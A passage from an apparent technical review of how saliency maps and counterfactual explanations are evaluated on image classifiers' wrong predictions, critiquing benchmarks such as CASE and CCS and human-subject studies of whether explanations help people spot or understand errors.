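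### Wrong predictions that change easily

Both benchmarks use the network's own answers to sort the pairs, and neither reports results separately for right and wrong predictions. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that misclassified images tend to lie significantly closer to the decision boundary, the line at which the network's answer changes. Slight alterations should therefore change wrong answers more often than right ones, and a filter like the one in FASS should remove a larger share of the errors. Neither benchmark tested this inference.

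An experiment on ImageNet offers indirect support. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructed photographs from a network's logits, then ran the network on the reconstructions. An ordinary network gave the reconstruction the same label as the original for 49.3% of the images it had classified correctly, but for only 29.9% of those it had misclassified. A filter that kept images at these rates would reduce the share of errors in a set from 20% to about 13%. The effect in FASS could be smaller, because reconstruction changes a photograph more than slight noise does.

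The remaining errors would also be a biased sample, tending to include confident mistakes, such as those caused by a strong background cue, and to exclude near ties between similar classes. Yet near ties may be especially informative, because a slight alteration that changes the answer offers a clue to what decided it.

In the invented bagel example, suppose JPEG compression blurs region A, the hole, so that the region adds 1.8 to the "bagel" logit instead of 3, and nothing else changes.

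| Region | Adds to "bagel" before | Adds to "bagel" after | Adds to "dough", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 7.8 | 8 |

The answer changes from "bagel" to "dough", the correct label. FASS would discard the pair. COSE would compare the "bagel" map from before the change with the "dough" map from after it. Both maps peak at region C, so COSE could penalise the method for low sensitivity even though both are accurate. Comparing the "bagel" maps from before and after is more useful, because only region A has changed, and that change corrected the mistake.

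## Tests that contrast the predicted class with another class

A map can depend on the network's weights, stay stable when the image changes slightly and still look the same for every class. If the network mistakes a hammer for a shovel and the maps for both classes highlight the same pixels, the maps don't show why it predicted "shovel" instead of "hammer". Some tests therefore compare the maps for two classes, while others change the image until the network predicts a chosen class.

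### Whether the map changes with the class

Williamson and colleagues make one map for the class that the network ranks first and another for the class it ranks second, then compare the top 5% of pixels in each. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are these two sets and each contains $k$ pixels, the agreement is

$$F=\frac{|T_1\cap T_2|}{k}.$$

Identical maps score 1, and two random maps score about 0.05. A method passes on a given network if its median agreement is significantly below 0.5, which is a lenient requirement. The researchers drew 1,000 images at random from the ImageNet validation set and kept those the network classified correctly. They tested Grad-CAM, four related methods and their own method, CASE, all of which combine the feature maps of a single layer.

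| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| LayerCAM | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

On DenseNet-201, every method passed when it used the last convolutional layer, but only Score-CAM and CASE passed when they used the normalisation layer just before the classifier. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether a method passes, and many users leave this setting at its default.

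Williamson and colleagues describe many of the maps as nearly identical, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. In nine of the ten failures, the statistics are clear evidence that the median agreement is above one half, but a failure alone does not show how far above.

CASE is a contrastive version of Grad-CAM. For each target class, it finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. Let $\gamma$ be the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to the feature maps, and $\bar\gamma$ the average gradient for the three other classes. CASE removes the part of $\gamma$ that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$:

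$$\gamma^{\perp}=\gamma-\frac{\langle\gamma,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

It then weights the feature maps with $\gamma^{\perp}$. This removes a shared direction, which is not quite the same as explaining the difference between two logits. If the gradient for the other classes doubled in size, the difference would change but $\gamma^{\perp}$ would not.

CASE passes the overlap test partly because it removes what the classes have in common. Random maps would pass too, so low agreement is not enough to show that a map is good. Williamson and colleagues therefore also hid the top 5% of pixels and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. On ResNet-50, the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference that could be due to chance. On VGG-19, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132).

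This second check tracks only the predicted class. As Williamson and colleagues point out, pixels that support both classes can matter more for confidence than pixels that separate them. A contrastive map should explain the balance between the two classes, but neither check measures whether hiding the highlighted pixels changes that balance.

### When two maps should overlap

Accurate maps for two similar classes can overlap, as in the bagel example. Williamson and colleagues expect the maps for "terrier" and "poodle" to differ less than those for "airplane" and "barbell", but their test applies the same threshold to every pair.

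Overlap between the maps for different classes is more suspicious if the classes have little in common. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation on a photograph of a chihuahua, and the maps for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball" were hard to tell apart. A dog's eyes and nose may well support both breeds, but it is less clear why they would support "tennis ball". Hiding the eyes and nose and checking the "tennis ball" logit would show whether that map was wrong.

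The same check could make the overlap test fairer. Both maps should highlight a region if hiding it lowers both logits by a similar amount, and they should differ there if hiding it lowers only one. For a misclassified image, the natural comparison is between the predicted class and the labelled class, but Williamson and colleagues left such images out.

### Measures for contrastive questions

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often evaluate saliency maps without saying which question the maps should answer. The paper sorts the questions by whether they name an alternative (contrastive) or not (pointwise), and by whether they concern one class or a group of classes.

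| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| Contrastive | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

A question can also contrast the predicted class with a group of classes, such as why the network chose "husky" over all other dogs. The answer can depend heavily on which classes are contrasted. Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. A deletion score tracks the probability of only one class, so it cannot show whether a map highlights what separates that class from another.

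Elisha and colleagues propose four measures. All of them black out the top 10% to 90% of pixels in steps of 10% and calculate the area under a curve. For a contrast between two classes, $c$ and $d$, the map ranks the pixels by how much they favour $d$ over $c$, and the measure is

$$\text{CCS}=\text{AUC}_\alpha\big[P_c(x_\alpha)-P_d(x_\alpha)\big],$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the image without the top share $\alpha$ of pixels. A good map finds the pixels that favour $d$, so removing them puts $c$ further ahead and gives a higher score.

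In their experiments, $c$ was the predicted class and $d$ its closest rival from the same group. To study a mistake, one could instead let $d$ be the wrong class that the network predicted and $c$ the correct class. A map would then score well if removing its top pixels put the correct class ahead. In the bagel example, maps that highlight the region that caused the error would score well.

The other three measures use groups of classes. One averages the fall in probability over all the classes in a group. Another combines the fall for one class with the rise for the rest of its group, and the last combines the fall for one group with the rise for another group.

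The table gives some of their ImageNet results for ResNet-50. CDROP is an older contrastive measure, and IIA (Iterated Integrated Attributions) extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network.

| Method | CCS (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | CDROP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 11.41 | 7.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 14.73 | 8.15 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 14.59 | 8.40 |
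| SHAP | 15.91 | 20.29 | 5.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 18.45 | 7.54 |

CCS and deletion rank the methods in almost the same order, but for CCS, Elisha and colleagues adapted each method to explain the difference between two classes. They do not give CCS scores for the ordinary maps, so the table cannot show whether a contrastive Grad-CAM map explains that difference better than an ordinary one.

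IIA ranked only third on CDROP, which Elisha and colleagues take as a sign that CDROP is flawed. They are assuming that IIA is the best method, which is what the measures are supposed to test. Three of these four researchers also helped develop IIA.

They also conclude from the higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes, which is doubtful. On ResNet-50, IIA scored 46.17 on the measure that averages over a group. Every group has at least five classes, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the published formula cannot give more than 0.2, or 20 if the scores are percentages. The researchers must have used a different scale or calculation, and scores on different scales cannot be compared to tell whether groups or single classes are easier to explain.

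### Automatic scores on misclassified images

Few studies report automatic scores for errors alone. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, do so for explanations in words. Their method, FaithTrace, chooses short phrases such as "orange mottled plumage":

1. Two AI models suggest 130 phrases, of which 100 describe the predicted class in general and 30 describe it as it appears in the photograph.
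2. A linear function links the classifier's internal features to those of CLIP, which can compare images with text. For each phrase $t$, this gives a direction $v_t$ in which the classifier's features $z$ would match the phrase better.
3. FaithTrace scores each phrase by how steeply the logit of the predicted class rises in that direction, $\nabla_z S_c(z)\cdot v_t$.
4. It returns the phrases with the highest scores.

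Yamauchi and colleagues also use the quantity in step 3, the directional score, to evaluate the results. In a further test, they move the features towards the phrase in steps of increasing size and add up the changes in

$$q_c=\sigma\Big(S_c-\max_{j\neq c}S_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This compares the predicted class with its strongest rival, so it is partly contrastive. They call the total the insertion score, although it involves changing internal features rather than pixels.

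The tests covered five networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images and, separately, 100 misclassified images per network. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, averaged over the three best phrases. The other two methods in the table choose from the same phrases by how well each phrase matches an image.

| Method | Directional score, 1,000 images | Directional score, misclassified | Insertion total, 1,000 images | Insertion total, misclassified |
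|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | −0.040 | −0.027 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| TEXTER | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.067 |
| FaithTrace | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.138 |

FaithTrace was bound to get the best directional score because it picks the phrases with the highest directional scores from a list that all the methods share. Its lead on the insertion total is better evidence, since that test uses larger steps and takes a rival class into account. But the test still moves the features in directions that FaithTrace selected for their effect on the logit.

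Insertion totals were higher on misclassified images, but this does not mean that errors are easier to explain. The function $\sigma$ is steepest when the two leading classes are nearly tied, so the same change in the logits has a larger effect on such images, which are probably more common among errors. Even random phrases had a total about 13 times as high on misclassified images as on correctly classified ones, calculated from unrounded totals.

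In one example, a network classified a jay as a little blue heron. FaithTrace selected "wetland habitat" as the explanation, while the other methods selected "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". Most training images of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background caused the error. This is plausible, but the directional score, like the plain gradient, measures sensitivity. It suggests that more wetland features would raise the "little blue heron" logit, not how much the wetland in this photograph contributed to it. Replacing the background and running the classifier again would test that contribution directly.

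### Removing regions until the answer is right

Vermeire and Martens take a more direct approach to errors. Their method, SEDC-T, searches for parts of the image whose removal makes the network give a chosen class, which for a misclassified image is the correct one:

1. Divide the photograph into segments, as LIME does.
2. Replace each segment on its own, for instance with blur or the average colour of the image, and check whether the network now gives the correct class.
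3. If no single segment is enough, take the one that brought the correct class closest to the predicted class, and try replacing each of the other segments as well.
4. Keep extending the most promising combination until the network gives the correct class or the time runs out.

SEDC-T found a solution for 29 of 30 photographs of tigers that MobileNet V2, a small ImageNet classifier, had classified as "tiger cat". In the two illustrated cases, the removed segments lie on the tiger's head or fur, as one would expect for such similar classes. For a beacon classified as "missile", the search removed clouds that resemble a missile's exhaust plume.

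For a larger test, Vermeire and Martens collected 29,275 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and selected the 2,121 that had been misclassified as one of the five most common wrong answers for their class. With a limit of 15 seconds per image, SEDC-T changed the prediction to the labelled class for 1,831 of them, or 86%. In all but one of the other 290, it at least narrowed the gap between the two classes' scores.

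Incomplete labels explain many of the failures. The search failed for 36 of 57 photographs labelled "mouse" (the computer device) but classified as "desk". Both objects are present in these pictures and the mouse is small, so "desk" is arguably correct and there may be no error to explain. In one picture where the network predicted "desktop computer", it did not recognise the mouse even when nothing else was visible.

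The 86% measures how often the search succeeds within the time limit. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the search tries many combinations and stops as soon as one works. If an image has 37 segments and the solution has two, the search has run the classifier at least 73 times. Some of these mistakes may also be near ties. Vermeire and Martens report no comparison with removing other segments of similar size.

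Vermeire and Martens compared their method with LIME and SHAP on 100 photographs of cats. They used SEDC, the simpler version of their search, which accepts any change of class. For comparison, they replaced the same number of segments, choosing those that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. This changed the predicted class in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP, so the segments these methods rank highest often do not determine the prediction. SEDC scored 100%, but only because it does not stop until the class changes.

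A small change in which pixels are visible can also change the answer. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call pixels sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking them changes the answer. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph as "ladybug" and gave the same answer when only a small set of pixels was visible. When Kelly and Chockler restored 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both figures), the answer changed to "eft", a young newt.

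Those extra pixels are also in the full photograph, which the network classifies as "ladybug". They changed the prediction only because most of the photograph was missing. Similarly, a segment that corrects a mistake in a partly blurred image may have contributed little to the mistake in the original.

### Adding what the picture lacks

Removing segments cannot reveal a mistake caused by something missing from the picture. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) therefore copy features from a second photograph, which the network assigns to the other class. The features come from the grid in the network's last convolutional layer. Their method tries replacing each cell in the first image's grid with each cell from the second's, keeps the replacement that most raises the other class's probability, and repeats this until the prediction changes.

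They tested the method on handwritten characters and on CUB-200, the bird dataset, but not on ImageNet. For the bird images, which were divided into a grid of 49 cells, the prediction changed after an average of 5.3 replacements if the other species was similar and 7.4 if it was chosen at random. The explanation depended on the other species, as it should. The most important cell in the original image was the same in 78% of comparisons between different photographs of the same other species, but in only 42% of comparisons between different other species.

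One of the two examples of errors is a red-winged blackbird that the network classified as a bronzed cowbird. The red spot on its wing was hard to see, and the method copied a red spot from another photograph. Two examples are too few to show how often such explanations are right.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) introduces LDCE, a method that changes the image itself. LDCE adds noise to the photograph, and a diffusion model then removes the noise. While it does so, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the other class, and a penalty keeps it close to the original.

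The gradient alone can produce tiny changes that sway the classifier but mean nothing to a person. Farid and colleagues therefore use it only where it points in roughly the same direction as the diffusion model's own signal for the target class. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet images, each with a target class similar to the original, LDCE changed the prediction to the target in 98.4% of cases without this filter and in 83.1% or 84.4% with it, depending on the diffusion model. A higher success rate therefore does not necessarily mean better explanations.

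The filter gives the diffusion model some influence over the result. If that model associates bald eagles with white heads, the new picture will tend to show a white head, even if some other change would have affected the classifier more. The changes also vary with the random noise, and Farid and colleagues recommend making several versions.

A visible, sensible change to an image can correct a classifier's answer without revealing why it was wrong. Suppose a network classifies a hammer as a shovel because of the lawn behind it. Making the hammer's head larger and clearer might raise the "hammer" logit enough to correct the answer, even though the lawn still supports "shovel" as strongly as before. The edited image would suggest that the network made the error because the head was too small or unclear, when the real cause was the lawn.

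### Predicting errors on new images

Farid and colleagues used LDCE to change images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified into images it classified correctly. From the results, they proposed three causes of error. To test these explanations, they found 50 new images for each cause on the internet and ran the classifier on them.

| Proposed cause of error | Error rate on 50 new images |
|---|---|
| Young bald eagles do not yet have white heads and tails | 88% |
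| Painted wooden spoons look like maracas | 74% |
| Sandals with closed toes look like running shoes | 48% |

This is stronger evidence than correcting a single classification, because a search can keep changing an image until the network classifies it correctly, whereas these predictions about the network could have failed. If the network had recognised most of the young eagles, the proposed cause would have been wrong or at least unimportant.

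The results leave some doubt about the causes. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet validation images, so an error rate of 88% is unusual. The figure for sandals is harder to interpret because it comes from only 50 images, which gives it a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and because the network may also do poorly on sandals with open toes. Images of ordinary sandals, unpainted spoons and adult eagles from the same sources would provide a fair comparison.

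Even a clear difference between the network's results on young and adult eagles would not prove that it relies on the white head. The rest of a young eagle's plumage also differs from an adult's, and the network may rely on that instead. A convincing explanation of a mistake needs two kinds of evidence. Predicting errors on new images can show that a network has trouble with a certain kind of picture, and changing one feature at a time, while altering as little else as possible, can help show which feature is responsible.

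Farid and colleagues also retrained the network's last layer on half of the new images. On the other half, the error rates fell by 40% for the eagles, 32% for the spoons and 16% for the sandals. The explanations were useful for finding training images that improved the network. But training on more young eagles would probably reduce the errors whichever feature had caused them, so the improvement does not confirm the explanation about white heads.

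## Experiments with people on right and wrong predictions

Most of the tests described so far run without anyone looking at the maps. Experiments with people can measure how useful or plausible an explanation is. Wrong predictions call for two different tasks, because a user who doesn't know the right answer needs to notice the mistake, while a developer who already knows about it wants to find the cause. A map could help with one task and be useless for the other.

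### Deciding whether an answer is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave the user's task to 320 members of the public. About half of them saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest saw only dogs. For each photograph, participants saw the class that a ResNet-34 had predicted and its confidence, and decided whether the class was right. Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the class and saw three training images of it. One group got no further help, and each of the other groups also saw one of the following:

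- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map
- a map from a program that outlines the most prominent object and ignores the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, judging by ResNet-34's internal responses.

The ImageNet experiment used 150 correctly classified photographs, 150 misclassified ones and 150 adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly so that the network would misclassify them. Across all three types, participants' average accuracy was 72.44% with confidence alone, 72.58% with Grad-CAM, 73.85% with Extremal Perturbation, 72.06% with the prominent-object maps and 76.08% with the similar images. Accuracy was significantly higher with the similar images than with Grad-CAM or the prominent-object maps, but did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map. Participants apparently gained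 little from what Grad-CAM showed about the classifier, since they did about as well with the prominent-object maps, which ignore the classifier.

These averages include twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* gives separate results for the unaltered photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The table converts these results into the percentage of the network's answers that participants accepted. A helpful explanation should raise acceptance of right answers and lower acceptance of wrong ones.

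| Help given | ImageNet, right answers | ImageNet, wrong answers | Dogs, right answers | Dogs, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6 | 39.2 | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 40.6 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
| Prominent object | 83.8 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 53.8 |
| Three similar images | 89.3 | 36.7 | 79.6 | 67.0 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made participants a little more likely to accept right predictions but did not help them reject wrong ones. Only the similar images helped with both. The differences are small, each group had only about 30 people, and the appendix reports no significance tests for the separate figures for right and wrong predictions.

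On images of dogs, participants in every group accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Those shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar images accepted about two thirds. In one example, the network classified an Eskimo dog as a malamute. The maps highlighted the dog's face, which seems a sensible basis for identifying any breed, and the similar images showed dogs that an amateur could hardly tell from the one in the photo.

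The similar images worked best when they made a contrast obvious. When the network classified a bee-eater as a lorikeet, for example, the images showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. The images also helped more when the network's confidence in its wrong answer was low. When it was below 30%, participants with similar images rejected 88.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 78.6% for those who saw only the confidence. When it was at least 80%, the figures were 44.8% and 43.2%, and participants with Grad-CAM rejected only 40.2%.

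### How an average can hide the mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on the whole ImageNet validation set, where most of the network's answers are right. By this estimate, participants would be correct 84.79% of the time with confidence alone and 88.77% with Grad-CAM. A rule that accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.55 would be correct 80.79% of the time.

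Grad-CAM therefore seems to help by four percentage points, but almost all of the gain comes from right answers that the network gave with high confidence. Participants accepted 98.0% of these with Grad-CAM and 92.2% without it, and such images make up about 68% of the dataset, so they alone add 3.9 points. With the same weights applied to the wrong answers only, participants would reject about 61% of them with Grad-CAM and 62% without it.

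With dogs, showing similar images gave the highest estimated overall accuracy, 82.88%, although it led participants to accept two thirds of the classifier's wrong predictions in the experiment. Reporting only overall accuracy on a realistic mix of images can therefore favour an explanation that makes people worse at noticing mistakes.

Some of the apparent over-trust was justified, because the experiment counted an answer as wrong whenever it differed from the ImageNet label. Nguyen and colleagues found debatable labels on about 63% of the medium-confidence images that participants got wrong when shown similar images. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed people every validation image that a ResNet-101 had misclassified, without any explanation. For 39.76% of the images, all five people asked said that the predicted class was relevant. Counting a prediction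 as correct when at least four of the five agreed lowers the network's error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%. A participant who accepts a "wrong" answer may therefore see an object that the label leaves out.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and the six who used similar images averaged 76.67%. This agrees with the larger experiment, but the groups are tiny. No experts worked without an explanation, so we cannot tell whether Grad-CAM helped or hindered them.

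### Choosing among explanations without class names

Someone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can judge a prediction of "lorikeet" without using the explanation. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) therefore hid the class names from participants in *HIVE*. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, using ImageNet and the bird photographs of CUB-200. In one task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for the predicted class and said whether the prediction was correct.

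With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, participants believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the incorrect ones. For birds, the figures were 72.4% and 67.2%. Results were similar for BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches. On ImageNet, participants who saw its explanations believed 66.0% of the correct predictions and 64.4% of the incorrect ones.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept evidence for whatever one has been told. But they had no group without explanations, because without class names or maps participants would have had nothing to judge. We therefore can't tell from their experiment whether the maps caused people to believe so many wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues did include a group without explanations, and found that Grad-CAM raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 1.4 percentage points on ImageNet and 2.2 on dogs. The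 clearest increase was 9.2 points, for Extremal Perturbation on dogs.

In their main task, Kim and colleagues showed participants maps for four classes side by side and asked them to pick the one for the correct class. Random guessing would score 25%. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, participants scored 51.2% when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. With 50 people, the second figure is not clearly better than chance. Telling participants the correct class did not help (49.2% and 27.2%), perhaps because they looked for the map that best outlined the named object.

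A low score on the network's mistakes does not necessarily mean that the maps are poor. When a network is wrong, it has scored the wrong class above the right one, and faithful maps may well make the wrong class look more convincing. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class the network had predicted, which is a fairer test of a map. For misclassified birds, participants with Grad-CAM picked the predicted class 53.6% of the time but the correct class only 26.4% of the time. The maps gave them some idea of what the network had predicted, but not of whether the prediction was right. On misclassified ImageNet photographs, they picked the predicted class only 35.6% of the time.

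*EPIC* (2025) found the same pattern on ImageNet and CUB-200 with explanations based on typical parts of training images. Participants recognised correct predictions better than chance but had trouble identifying incorrect ones. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) also uses a four-option task with bird species hidden. Its instructions warn participants that the true species may not be the one the network predicts, which should make them less likely to confuse the two.

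### Guessing what the network got wrong

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether saliency maps help people understand a known mistake. They showed online workers ImageNet photographs that a network had misclassified, told them the correct class, and asked them to guess the network's wrong answer from five options. One group also saw five saliency maps of each photograph, three from Extremal Perturbation and one each from Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. If the maps explain the mistake, this group should guess better than workers who saw only the photograph.

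The maps made the guesses less accurate. Accuracy fell from 81% without maps to 73% with them in one experiment, and from 73% to 63% in another. Shen and Huang sorted the mistakes by their apparent cause.

| Apparent cause of the mistake | Experiment 1: no maps | Experiment 1: maps | Experiment 2: no maps | Experiment 2: maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object looks like another class | 76% | 77% | 52% | 57% |
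| Network named another object in the picture | 77% | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| Whole object looks like another class | 87% | 71% | 84% | 66% |
| Network relied on the surroundings | 75% | 54% | 59% | 41% |
| Label is wrong | 78% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| All mistakes | 81% | 73% | 73% | 63% |

The second experiment is better evidence because both groups saw the same 200 photographs and nobody was in both groups. In the first, the two groups of guesses were about different photographs, and most of the workers took part both with and without maps.

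In both experiments, the maps did significant harm when the object resembled another class and when the network seemed to have relied on the surroundings. The harm in the latter case is surprising, because a map that highlights the background should be most informative for such errors. In one such error, the network predicted "shower curtain" for a picture of a bathroom without a curtain. But the second experiment included only 18 errors of this kind, and Shen and Huang assigned the causes by looking at the pictures, so they did not know what the network had used.

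Shen and Huang drew the four other options at random from the remaining classes, which limits what the experiment can show. If a network classifies a hammer as a shovel and the other options are "goldfish", "espresso", "volcano" and "poodle", a worker can guess "shovel" without a map. Workers without maps did far better than the 20% expected by chance, so the maps had less room to improve their accuracy and could distract them from an obvious answer. Options taken from the network's highest-ranked classes would be a harder test.

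Because the workers saw all five maps together, the experiment also cannot show which kind of map did the harm or whether one map alone would have helped. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may not have been accurate enough, that heatmaps may be a poor format for this purpose, or that the methods may work badly on images the classifier gets wrong. They did not test these possibilities.

### Learning to predict the network

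Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that maps helped with some tasks. Their participants studied a network's answers to 15 photographs in three sessions of five, with or without maps. After each session, they had to predict its answers for seven new photographs. They saw no maps at this stage, so they could not read the answer off a map and had to apply what they had learned. If $K$ is the number of photographs studied, the usefulness of a method is

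$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\text{accuracy after studying }K\text{ photographs with maps}}{\text{accuracy after studying the same photographs without maps}}.$$

A score above 1 means that the maps helped. About 240 people took part in each of three tasks:

- A network told huskies from wolves, but relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- A network told apart two families of leaves that differ in fine details such as their veins.
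- An ImageNet network, ResNet-50, classified kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused.

In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong, so a participant who simply named the animal would predict its answers poorly. The table gives the overall scores for the three sessions.

| Maps shown during the sessions | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
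| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. By the last session, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

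Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of the image the network used but not which features of that part mattered. The location is enough if the evidence is snow, but a highlighted ear does not show whether the network responded to its shape, size or colour. In support, they found that maps were less useful in tasks where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, and these regions looked very similar in the fox task. The three tasks also differed in other ways, including the network and the difficulty of the images, so this comparison does not establish that the similarity was the cause. But the explanation fits the bark and dog examples, where maps for different classes highlighted the same place.

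The husky result seems to conflict with that of Shen and Huang, who found that maps hurt most when the network had apparently relied on the surroundings. The results possibly differ because the husky network kept making the same kind of mistake, so participants could learn a rule from several examples, while Shen and Huang's workers saw unrelated mistakes and had to understand each from a single photograph. If so, maps are better for revealing a pattern in a network's mistakes than for explaining an isolated mistake. Nobody has compared the two situations directly with the same network and maps.

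### Whether explanations of mistakes seem reasonable

In the experiments discussed so far, participants' answers could be scored as right or wrong. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) instead asked for opinions about explanations of mistakes. They trained VGG-16 to recognise 20 kinds of animal and showed people photographs it had misclassified, along with saliency maps for the true and the predicted class. Participants rated how far they agreed that the maps justified the mistake, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

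The average ratings for nine methods ranged only from 3.11 for Integrated Gradients to 3.38 for GradientSHAP, with Grad-CAM at 3.22. All were just above 3, which meant "neither agree nor disagree". This result is less positive than Selvaraju and colleagues' conclusion that seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations. Each survey had only 20 to 25 responses, and individual ratings usually varied by more than a point, so the order of the methods means little.

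People could not always use highly rated maps. FullGrad received the second-highest rating for explaining mistakes. But in another of their experiments, participants had to pick the map for the true class from four maps, and they succeeded only 23.7% of the time with FullGrad, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 43.9% of the time.

Stock and Cisse found that an explanation could make a wrong prediction more believable. They altered photographs from 20 ImageNet classes until a ResNet-101 misclassified most of them. Some people saw the whole altered image with the wrong class, and others saw only the eight superpixels that LIME ranked highest. At least four of five people agreed with the wrong class for 22.01% of the whole images and 30.80% of the LIME explanations.

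Stock and Cisse regard this as a benefit, because the explanations made the errors look less serious. In some cases, LIME drew attention to an object that supported the answer, such as a tripod. In others, it left only an ambiguous patch that could pass for a torch or a honeycomb. Hiding most of the photograph removed the evidence that would have shown a viewer these answers were wrong, which is a drawback for users who need to catch mistakes. The effect could be smaller for a heatmap shown next to the full photograph.

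### How people would correct the image

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues asked people to produce explanations themselves. Their 42 participants saw 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, such as a 5 classified as a 3. For each digit, they were told the right and wrong answers, then edited the image to help the network classify it correctly. Five other people did the same with 30 simple drawings. The researchers compared these edits with counterfactual explanations from four computer methods.

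People changed the pictures much more than most of the methods did. When the network had classified a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades. The methods that produced an answer changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. Half of the people who edited digits were told to make the smallest possible changes. They changed the digits less than the other people did, but still more than the methods did. The network's average confidence in the right answer was 0.94 for the digits people edited and between 0.33 and 0.66 for those edited by the four methods.

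To compare the two, Delaney and colleagues averaged all the human versions of each picture. Averaging cannot exaggerate the size of the changes, because those that differ between people partly cancel out. But it could make the result look more typical of its class than any one person's drawing, which may partly explain their finding that people move a picture towards a typical example.

Delaney and colleagues treat the human versions as the ground truth for judging the computer methods. This is a reasonable test of plausibility, but not of faithfulness. Someone who adds rotor blades shows what a good drawing of a helicopter needs, but may not know why the network classified the original as a mushroom. If the cause was a small curve that a person would never notice, a method that changed only that curve would be more faithful but less like the human answers. The experiment also used simple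 black-and-white pictures, so the results may not carry over to ImageNet photographs, where people can rarely redraw the object.

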